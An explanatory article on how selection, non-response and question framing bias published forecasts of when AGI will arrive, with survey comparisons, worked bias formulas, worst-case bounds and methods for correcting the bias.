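# Selection effects and bias in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

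## What are selection effects in AI timeline forecasts?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given either as a date or as the probability of reaching that level by a date. Most public debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, though the exact criterion varies by source. The forecasts come from groups such as researchers who answered an email, forecasters who registered on a website, or traders who put money on a contract. A selection effect is a difference between such a group's forecast and the wider population's that results from how people came to be in the group. It is usually called self-selection when it results from people's own decisions to join, answer or stay.

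Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by many years. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Its respondents answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median date for AGI among experts who answered in April and May 2026. On Metaculus, where anyone can register and forecast, the 50% date in February 2026 was 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

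Some of that seventeen-year spread comes from differences in the questions, not in who answered them. HLMI means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that test too strict, because robots lag behind, and also too lax, because a system could pass it and still fail at most remote jobs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, suspect that the need for checkable conditions makes the dates on forecasting platforms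 earlier. AGI may already be here under a still looser test. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% said it was, though a poll of that size is weak evidence about the field.

The Institute's 2050 also carries a condition. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens at all. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, on that condition, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Somebody who held exactly those views would reach an unconditional 50% only where the conditional curve reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. So the date slides to roughly 2057 with no change of opinion or of membership. (These are medians of separate answers,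 which makes the sum a rough one.)

### How each kind of source arrives at a number

In a survey, organisers write to a list of people once and each person answers alone. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into one. The headline date is the year when the combined curve crosses 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

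An expert panel has a standing membership. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its panel from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters, sends them new questions every month, and reports the median answer. Because the members stay mostly the same, the organisers can repeat a question and see whose answers have changed.

Forecasting tournaments have a fixed set of questions and a closing date, and organisers usually score entrants as the answers become known. Some also include debate among entrants. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) took part in months of structured deliberation. Its 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition.

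Visitors to an open forecasting platform sign themselves up instead of being selected from a list. They choose the questions that interest them and can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a running figure and scores them once the question resolves. The Metaculus AGI date is based on nearly 2,000 responses.

Prediction markets combine forecasts through a price instead of an average. When a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035 trades at 30 cents, the market's probability is about 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy, which raises the price, and a trader with more money can raise it further. But few people have a reason to hold such a contract for a decade, because their capital is locked up until it resolves. Sarma and colleagues stress this weakness.

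### Where selection enters

Selection effects begin when people choose their careers, often years before anyone asks them for a forecast. Students who expect AI to remake the economy have more reason to enter the field than those who find the idea silly, and people with that expectation have even more reason to found an AI company. 80,000 Hours describes company leaders, who were talking about AGI within two to five years, as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI". Sarma and colleagues make a weaker claim about researchers in general, writing that selection may over-represent those who are optimistic about the field's potential.

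The organizers then list the people to invite, and this list is called the sampling frame. For its latest survey, AI Impacts listed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that researchers at the frontier companies probably carry too little weight in the result, because their employers publish less and less at those venues. Many of these researchers were never invited. If they expect HLMI sooner than academics do, then 2042 is too late as a summary of the profession's opinion.

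Invitations also affect who makes the forecasts. Survey organisers can only contact authors whose addresses they find, and tournament organisers often invite people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned that title by forecasting political events, and 80,000 Hours treats their lack of AI expertise as a reason to doubt the late dates they gave for advanced AI.

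AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Those replies could be unrepresentative if the other 90% think differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case of a self-selected group, the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. These figures concern danger rather than dates, and the paper lists self-selection as only one likely cause of the difference, alongside the different populations, an added phrase in the question, tick-boxes instead of free numbers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

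On an open platform, selection happens mainly when people choose which questions to answer. A Metaculus user who finds AGI dull can forecast elections instead, and the AGI date they would have given is never recorded. 80,000 Hours says the AGI forecasts seem to come from people who are "unusually into AI".

Panels lose members over time, which researchers call attrition. In its eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first wave about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Among the 264 people who completed both waves, the expected impact rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, on a scale whose top level is ten. If the Institute had compared everyone in the first wave with everyone in the eighth, the expected impact could have risen just because sceptics had lost interest and left. Comparing the same people across waves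 avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how the views of those who left have changed.

The last selection effect is the choice of whom to quote, which reaches more readers than any survey. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) opened with quotations from some of the "most alarmed and influential voices" in AI safety. One was from Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion (a runaway loop of AI improving AI) in 2027. The magazine did warn that the most extreme near-term fears are outliers even in that small community. Survey authors quoted by Tech Brew (2025) similarly complained that company heads, evangelists and self-proclaimed experts are prominent in the debate as a whole, while their survey found a wider range of hopes and fears among working researchers.

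### Expertise, wording and incentives

A group may give unusual dates because its members know more. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before outsiders do, and 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most right about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. Selection and expertise occur together in practice because the career that selected these leaders for enthusiasm also gave them access. Selection concerns how the group came to differ from everyone else, whereas expertise is a reason to expect its forecasts to be more accurate, and only a record of accuracy can support that expectation. Knowledge also doesn't determine a date, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, according to Sarma and colleagues.

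Framing effects are changes in answers caused by the wording or format of a question, and they can occur even when the people asked are alike. AI Impacts demonstrates this within its own surveys by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the questions, so that the groups are similar. In the latest edition, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI but 2098 for the point when every occupation could be automated. 80,000 Hours objects that occupations are just bundles of tasks, so it is hard to see why they should take 56 years longer. That gap arose within a single pool of respondents, yet it is more than three times the 17-year gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Some of it reflects a real difference in definition. Where the definition stays fixed, Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, which could still account for most of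 the 17-year gap even if the two groups of forecasters were alike.

Incentives can also affect people's answers after they have joined a group of forecasters. An executive who is raising money gains from predicting a near date, whatever he privately believes, and a trader with shares in an AI company may want to move a thinly traded market to influence what others say about AI. In principle, an experiment could isolate this effect by changing the reward for the same people and checking whether their answers change. Other payments are meant to reduce selection effects by changing who replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project pays respondents about $50 each to raise the response rate and so reduce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not.

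### Why a gap does not show which group is wrong

Suppose a platform's users forecast AGI in 2033 and a panel of experts forecasts it in 2050. If AGI arrives in 2034, the panel's forecast was much too late; if in 2049, the platform's was much too early; and if in 2070, both were much too early. The forecasts are seventeen years apart in every case, so the gap can't be used to work out which case holds.

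An unrepresentative sample of forecasters is not necessarily mistaken, since even a perfectly representative sample can inherit its field's errors. 80,000 Hours regards the broad survey of published researchers as less prone to selection effects than the views of company leaders. Yet in 2022 those researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code only around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The early arrival of one milestone does not show that the enthusiasts' dates for AGI are right.

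Another difficulty is that "the wider population" can mean several things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' date is therefore early compared with the public's but late compared with the superforecasters'. Anyone who claims that selection has made a date too early needs to say which population would have given the right one, and people don't do this in most arguments about AI timelines.

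### Scores, calibration and overconfidence

We can find out who is wrong only by scoring forecasts of events whose outcomes are known. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a certain model will be released by June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is released by then and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

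Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a person gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them occur, that person is well calibrated at 70%. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely to occur. For example, if three of ten events will occur, a forecaster who gives 30% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecaster who gives 80% to the three that occur and 10% to the other seven scores 0.019.

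Forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, or their ranges too narrow, for their record. For example, someone who gives each of twenty events a 95% chance is overconfident if only fourteen of them (70%) occur. When forecasting dates, they are overconfident if ranges that should contain the true year 90% of the time contain it only 50% of the time.

Expecting AGI early doesn't make a forecaster overconfident. Someone who predicts 2030 with wide uncertainty is less confident than someone who insists on 2080 to within a year or two. A wide group forecast also doesn't prove that its members are individually uncertain. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A spread that wide could come from averaging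 many narrow forecasts centred on different years, or many cautious ones.

No group of forecasters has a track record on AGI itself, as Sarma and colleagues note of surveyed experts. Good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to an event without precedent. Forecasters can build a track record only on nearer milestones, such as the longest software task that an AI model will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026.

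## How far can self-selection move a group forecast?

Self-selection shifts a group's average forecast only when willingness to take part goes together with opinion. If sceptics and enthusiasts are equally likely to answer a survey, even a 10% response rate gives the right average, apart from chance. Survey statisticians have a short formula for the error that arises when they are not equally likely:

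bias of the respondents' mean ≈ Cov(p, y) ÷ p̄

Here y is a person's opinion, such as the year in which they expect AGI, and p is the probability that they respond if invited. The average of p across the population is p̄, which is also the expected response rate. Cov(p, y) is the covariance of response probability and opinion. It is calculated by multiplying each person's difference from the average p, above or below, by their date's difference from the average date, then averaging the products over everyone. The covariance is negative when people with early dates are more likely to respond, positive when people with late dates are more likely to, and zero when response probability and dates have no linear relation. Dividing by p̄ means the same covariance produces a larger error when few people respond.

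Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the formula to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem. They also point out that non-response makes the covariance hard to estimate in practice, since nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 expect AGI in 2035 and 80 expect it in 2055. Their mean forecast is 2051. Survey organisers invite all 100, and 40% of the 2035 group respond but only 10% of the 2055 group. That makes eight respondents from each group, and their mean forecast is 2045, six years earlier than the mean for the whole field.

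The formula gives the same answer. The average response probability is 16 ÷ 100 = 0.16. The 2035 group's response probability is 0.24 above that average and its date is 16 years before the mean, so the product is 0.24 × (−16) = −3.84. For the 2055 group, the product is −0.06 × 4 = −0.24. Weighting the products by each group's share of the field gives a covariance of 0.2 × (−3.84) + 0.8 × (−0.24) = −0.96. Dividing this by the average response probability gives −0.96 ÷ 0.16 = −6 years.

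The median behaves less predictably. The true median is 2055, because four-fifths of the field give that date. The 16 respondents split evenly between 2035 and 2055, so the usual convention puts their median halfway, at 2045, a date that no one in the field expects. One more reply would move the median to 2035, twenty years too early, if it came from the 2035 group, or to the correct date if it came from the 2055 group. The table shows what happens as the 2035 group becomes more likely to respond.

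| Response rate of the 2035 group, relative to the 2055 group | Respondents' mean | Respondents' median |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 2053 | 2055 |
| The same | 2051 | 2055 |
| Twice as high | 2048 | 2055 |
| Four times as high | 2045 | anywhere from 2035 to 2055 |
| Eight times as high | 2042 | 2035 |

Real opinions about AGI are spread more smoothly than these two camps, so the median moves more gradually. If forecasts are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, and people who forecast a date before 2050 respond at twice the rate of those who forecast a later one, the median moves from 2050 to 2045 and the mean moves from 2050 to about 2047.

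Selection can only change how much weight each existing opinion gets, so no pattern of response could push the mean in the worked example earlier than 2035, the earliest date anyone in it gives. Selection therefore cannot move the average much in a field that broadly agrees, but it can among AI researchers, whose dates differ by decades. The same arithmetic applies to an open platform if p is the chance that somebody forecasts a given question. In a prediction market, a person's weight also depends on how much money they stake.

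### Why more respondents do not help

If the field were 100 times larger and the response rates stayed the same, there would be 1,600 respondents, half of them would still say 2035, and the mean would still be 2045. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about five years either way with 16 respondents to about six months with 1,600. The larger survey would look far more precise, but self-selection would bias its mean by just as much.

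Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that, in general, adding respondents at the same response rate does not solve the problem of missing data. Solving it takes a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing people. Their earlier paper on election polls, *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), discusses a New York Times/Siena College poll whose callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski's measure, which adds the largest possible bias to the sampling error, gives about 49 points if nothing is known about the people who didn't answer. A larger poll with the same response rate would reduce only the sampling error.

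Averaging also fails to remove the errors that a whole field shares, for instance because its forecasters trust the same chart of past progress. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation (a typical size) of σ, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error among n forecasters is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If σ is 10 years and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of ten forecasters is typically off by about 3.2 years and the average of a thousand by 0.3. But if ρ is 0.5, the average of ten is typically off by about 7.4 years and the average of a thousand by 7.1. Self-selection could plausibly raise ρ, because people who join a group for the same reason may rely on the same arguments. This error is separate from the six-year gap in the worked example, which is only the difference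 between the respondents' forecasts and those of their own field.

### Does a low response rate mean a large bias?

In the worked example, suppose that the organisers double both response rates, to 80% and 20%. Twice as many people answer, in the same proportions, so the mean is still 2045. The overall response rate rises from 16% to 32%, but the bias is unchanged.

Evidence from general survey research fits this. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, gathered 59 studies designed to measure non-response bias. These studies got information about people who didn't answer from sources such as detailed sampling lists, administrative records, and follow-ups with people who had not responded at first. Across 959 estimates from those surveys, the response rate had very little correlation with the bias, according to *Response Rates and Responsive Design*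 (2017), a post on a survey-methods blog.

The post also describes a re-analysis by Brick and Tourangeau, who objected that the 959 estimates are clustered in 59 surveys. They gave each survey a single combined bias score, and their results depended somewhat on how they calculated it. How bias is scored matters because bias depends on the question as much as on the survey. A poll of AI researchers could be accurate about which programming languages they use but badly wrong about AGI if enthusiasm for AGI affects who replies and programming language preference doesn't.

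A high response rate still helps, because it limits how large the bias can be. The formula implies that the bias can't exceed √((1 − p̄) ÷ p̄) standard deviations of opinion, which is three standard deviations at a 10% response rate, one at 50%, and a third of one at 90%. A low response rate therefore makes a large bias possible, but doesn't show that there is one.

### The worst case

The economist Charles Manski proposed asking what a survey reveals if we assume nothing at all about the people who didn't respond. Take the share of a field that expects AGI by some year. It has a known part and an unknown part:

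population share = response rate × respondents' share + non-response rate × non-respondents' share

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and half of the respondents expect AGI by a given year. If none of the non-respondents agree, the share of everyone invited who expect AGI by then is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. If all of them agree, it is 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%. The width of this range equals the non-response rate, however many people the organisers invited. At the 10% response rate of the latest AI Impacts survey, the same split among respondents would give a range from 5% to 95%.

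Self-selection can distort the median date even more. When fewer than half of the invited people respond, the non-respondents are a majority, so if they would all have given the same date, that date would be the median for everyone invited. In the worst case, then, that median could be any date, whatever the respondents said.

Bounds this wide rarely help with decisions. The statistician William Cochran tried this approach on surveys in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were often very conservative, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Assumptions about the non-respondents narrow the range, as this table shows for the same survey.

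| Assumption about the non-respondents | Share of the field expecting AGI by that year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| They are no more likely than respondents to expect it | 7.5% to 50% |
| Their share is within 20 points of the respondents' share | 33% to 67% |
| Their share is within 10 points of the respondents' share | 41.5% to 58.5% |
| They are just like the respondents | 50% |

Somebody who believes that enthusiasts are more likely to reply would choose the second row, which at least rules out a majority. Readers assume the last row, usually without noticing, when they take a survey's headline figure as the view of the whole field. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that, except in special cases, a survey with non-response can't produce a single number without an untestable assumption of this sort. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off Manski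 calls the law of decreasing credibility. In a survey of incomes, tax records can suggest whether 10 or 20 points is reasonable, but there is no similar record of people's private opinions about AGI.

### Ways to detect or correct the bias

The most common correction is weighting. If the organisers know that a fifth of the field works in industry but half the respondents do, they can count each industry reply for less. In the worked example, this removes the bias if the 2035 group are exactly the industry researchers, because the eight early replies then stand for 20 people, the eight late ones stand for 80, and the mean returns to 2051. It removes none of the bias if industry and academia contain the same mix of opinions and the 2035 group is keener to reply in both. Weighting assumes that respondents and non-respondents are alike within each category, and the categories available (country,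 seniority, employer) may have little to do with why someone answers a survey about AGI. Dominitz and Manski note that weighting can even increase the bias.

The organisers can also follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't respond. If they persuade nearly all of that sample to answer, they learn what the non-respondents think with few assumptions. This is expensive, and organisers may be tempted to pursue the easiest cases instead. *Science and survey management* describes a phase of the US National Survey of Family Growth that favoured people who seemed likely to respond. This tends to produce more interviews at a lower cost per interview, but it can also add more of the kinds of people who were already well represented.

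Organisers who can't do that can compare early and late responders. If those who reply after the third reminder give later dates than those who reply at once, perhaps those who never reply would give even later dates. This assumes that opinion keeps changing in the same direction as reluctance to reply increases. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops a more formal version that uses repeated requests to estimate the population's answer from respondents' data alone.

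Models based on the work of the economist James Heckman use one equation for whether a person responds and another for what they think. They estimate any correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations and use it to predict the missing opinions. Reliable predictions require a variable that changes people's chance of responding without changing their opinions. They also require an assumption about the shape of the relationship between the unexplained parts, usually that they follow a joint bell curve, and researchers can't check that assumption for people who never respond.

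Randomised incentives provide the missing ingredient. The organisers offer different payments to groups chosen by lot, so that the groups hold the same opinions on average before anybody replies. If the groups' average answers then differ, and the money hasn't changed what people say, willingness to respond must be related to opinion. Suppose that in the worked example a payment raises everybody's chance of responding by ten percentage points. The paid version of the survey has ten respondents who say 2035 and 16 who say 2055, with a mean of about 2047, against 2045 in the unpaid version. About 1,500 invitations for each version would be enough to detect that gap four times out of five. Subtracting one version from the other also shows what the extra respondents think: two say 2035 and eight say 2055, a mean of 2051. (This matches the true mean only because the payment affected everybody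 equally.)

The test can miss a real bias. If the payment doubled both groups' response rates instead, both versions would give 2045 and the organisers would find no difference, despite a six-year error. Organisers can't run the test at all if they offer everybody the same payment.

### A test of the corrections against the truth

Researchers can rarely check these methods, because they rarely know what the non-respondents would have said. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown for which government records showed the earnings and employment of everyone in the sample, including those who never replied. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults in April 2020 and invited 92% of them to answer online. The researchers randomly gave each person a 0, 1, 5, 7 or 10% chance of winning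 a card worth 1,000 kroner (about $110) for completing the survey. The response rate was 45.7% among those offered nothing and about 51.6% among those offered the two highest chances.

The respondents earned more than the population, and the incentive widened the gap. Monthly earnings before the lockdown averaged $3,096 in the population. Respondents who had been offered nothing earned 18% more than that, and those with the best chances of a reward earned 30% more. The research network J-PAL had told researchers that the risk of bias rises as participation falls, but it changed its advice after this study.

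When Dutz and colleagues weighted respondents by age, gender, schooling and immigration status, the error in the estimated rate of job loss among those with the best chances rose from 2.1 percentage points to 4.6. They then tried other methods, using only the data a survey analyst would have had. The table gives the results for employment before the lockdown, when the true rate was 57%.

| Method | Estimated employment | Main assumption |
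|---|---|---|
| Average of respondents offered nothing | 63% | Non-respondents are like respondents |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% | None |
| Worst-case bounds with randomised incentives | 34% to 83% | The incentive groups start out alike |
| Straight-line selection model | 77% | Employment changes steadily with reluctance |
| Heckman model | 83% | The unexplained parts follow a joint bell curve |

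The two models did worse than no correction. The people brought in by the incentive were more likely to be employed than the other respondents, so the models predicted that those who still didn't respond were even more likely to be employed, but only about half of them had jobs. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. Those who decline may be busy with well-paid work, while those who miss the email may have weaker ties to the labour market. Respondents' earnings support this explanation. People who replied promptly without an incentive had earned about $3,750 a month, those who replied only because of the incentive about $6,800 (a rough estimate from a small group), and those who replied only after a late reminder about $3,240. An analyst looking only at the reminders would have drawn the opposite conclusion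 about the non-respondents from one looking only at the incentives.

The researchers built a model with both kinds of non-respondent, assuming on the advice of Statistics Norway's staff that 40% of people never saw an invitation. The model's bounds contained the true value for five of the six outcomes they checked. A stricter version gave narrower bounds, such as $2,342 to $3,546 for earnings after the lockdown, which were actually $2,981. But its lower bound for earnings before the lockdown was $4,171, about 35% too high, while the plain average for respondents who were offered no incentive was only 18% too high.

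These findings concern jobs and pay. AI timelines would be harder to correct in one respect, because the model assumes that a person's answer doesn't depend on when they give it. Dutz and colleagues consider this reasonable for facts about the past, such as last month's earnings, but less so for beliefs about current or future events. A researcher who answers an AI survey after the third reminder may have seen a new model released since the first. If late respondents forecast an earlier or later arrival date, the difference could therefore reflect the news rather than the kind of person who replies late.

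## Do people drawn to AGI expect it sooner?

Even if every invited researcher answered a survey, their choice of career could bias the results. AI Impacts, in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, reasons that people's forecasts depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their reading of the history of technology. Career choice can therefore select for optimism when people enter AI and again when some of them specialise in AGI. Both groups would give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who knew as much about AI.

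This can happen even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose a large class of equally well-informed students predict when AGI will arrive, and their dates form a bell curve around 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the fifth with the earliest dates go into AGI research, their average date is 2029 and everyone else's is 2055. If AGI then arrives in 2050, the average for the whole class is right, but the AGI researchers' average is 21 years too early and everyone else's is five years too late. In practice the split is less sharp, because students also choose a field for its pay, its supervisors or their own talents.

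### Predictions that people made in public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results that the compilers had entered as one person's prediction, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions. The total fell from 95 to 65, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

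The predictors phrased their forecasts in different ways, so AI Impacts converted each statement, where it could, into the earliest year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" becomes 2045. This method can mislead, because if somebody says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, it records their prediction as 3000 even if they expect AI much sooner. The table shows the predictions made since 2000.

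| Group | Number of predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the median prediction from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. Both groups include people who expect AI soon, but the AGI group has few who expect it very late, as we'd expect if sceptics stay out of AGI research. However, the groups have only 13 and 16 predictions, so the figures at either end depend on one or two people. The predictions were also made over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier, which could explain part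 of the gap.

AI Impacts concludes that selection probably makes AGI researchers' dates too early by at most the size of the gap, roughly two decades, but warns that expertise is hard to exclude as an explanation. Wishful thinking and the common habit of underestimating how long projects take could also contribute. The effect of selection could exceed two decades if working on AGI teaches people how hard it is. Their experience would then push their dates later, and selection would have to move them more than two decades earlier to leave the same gap. The data count against another explanation, that people predict AI within their own lifetimes, because the correlation between a predictor's age and the number of years they expected to wait was almost zero (−0.017).

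### Why early dates reach print more often

Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, and a publisher has more reason to buy that book. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, also gives a hypothetical example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so anyone who collects predictions from the books finds only the early ones.

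People who collect forecasts can also add bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human) by 2029. The original MIRI collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and ignored Kapor's. One of the biases, however, favors both very early and very late dates, because people tend to state beliefs that they think are unusual.

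To estimate the total effect, AI Impacts compared the public predictions with surveys of similar people. Answering a survey takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so people need less motivation to respond. AI researchers gave a median of 2062 in one set of interviews, compared with 2051 in the public predictions. AGI researchers gave 2031 in the same interviews and 2040 in a 2009 conference survey, compared with 2033 in the public predictions. Results from three other surveys fell within the range of the public predictions. From these comparisons, AI Impacts estimates that the bias is less than a decade, though it calls this estimate very rough.

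In 1973, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the MIRI collection with Kaj Sotala, found that Michie's respondents were much more pessimistic than the people who had volunteered predictions, though he treats this as a single data point. The poll also coincided with the Lighthill report, a harsh British review of AI research, so the pessimism may have been specific to that time.

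### Surveys that compared groups

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is an easier standard than AI Impacts uses. The dates in the table are the years by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of HLMI.

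| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| AGI: participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| EETN: members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| TOP100: the most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
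| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The AGI group gave the earliest date and had the highest response rate. It made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the respondents, and its median of 2040 is also the overall median. Averaging the four group medians gives about 2045 if they are weighted by replies and about 2048 if they are weighted by invitations, though this is only a rough guide because medians don't average exactly. Unequal response between groups therefore made the combined date perhaps two or three years earlier, on top of any bias within each group. The response rates may reflect familiarity as well as enthusiasm, since Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI and PT-AI conferences and their attendees knew who was asking.

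The ten-year gap between the AGI and TOP100 groups also depends on using medians. Their mean dates were 2073 and 2072, both pulled up by a few extremely late answers. The groups differed more clearly about what comes after HLMI. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 respondent gave 50%.

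The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the respondents' dates were too early. Müller and Bostrom had anticipated this problem and asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise was misguided. They then randomly chose 28 people who hadn't replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The one from PT-AI gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean, while the two from TOP100 gave dates earlier than their group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but that the sample is too small for a confident judgement.

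Three answers are enough to establish that some non-respondents expect HLMI early, but too few to give a good estimate of how many do. Suppose that 70% of non-respondents expected it later than their group's median. A random sample of three would still include at least two who expected it earlier about one time in five. These three also weren't a random sample, since they answered after a personal appeal. The other 25 stayed silent, and Dreyfus had already explained why a committed sceptic might do so.

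Surveys held only at AGI conferences can't compare AGI enthusiasts with other people. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at such a conference in 2009, on paper and without anonymity. Müller and Bostrom report that the respondents gave a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2040 and of it doing research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. In a 2011 survey of 35 people at another conference, many of whom had also attended the 2009 one, the date for human-level AI was 2050.

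*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) provides a better comparison. In 2018 the researchers approached random attendees at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and at a Prague meeting on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. About four in ten of those who gave an email address completed the survey in each city (119 of 286 in Stockholm and 45 of 120 in Prague). Assuming the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, Prague attendees expected a broadly capable system that can do 90% of paid human tasks in about half as many years as Stockholm attendees with the same kind of job, region and gender. The difference was smaller (about 30%) and statistically weaker for a collection of narrow systems that could together do half of those tasks, so the two groups disagreed most about the kind of AI that the Prague meeting was about.

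Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which non-experts interested in AI also gave early dates. The median forecasts from his two groups of AI and robotics experts were 2065 and 2061, while the median from 548 people who answered through an online article about a poker-playing AI was 2039. These readers chose to read about AI and then to answer the survey, so they don't represent the public, but their early dates can't have come from professional knowledge.

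### Laboratory staff and safety researchers in 2025 and 2026

All those surveys predate ChatGPT, and their forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies compare AI company staff, safety researchers and other academics, though none includes forecast dates from all three groups.

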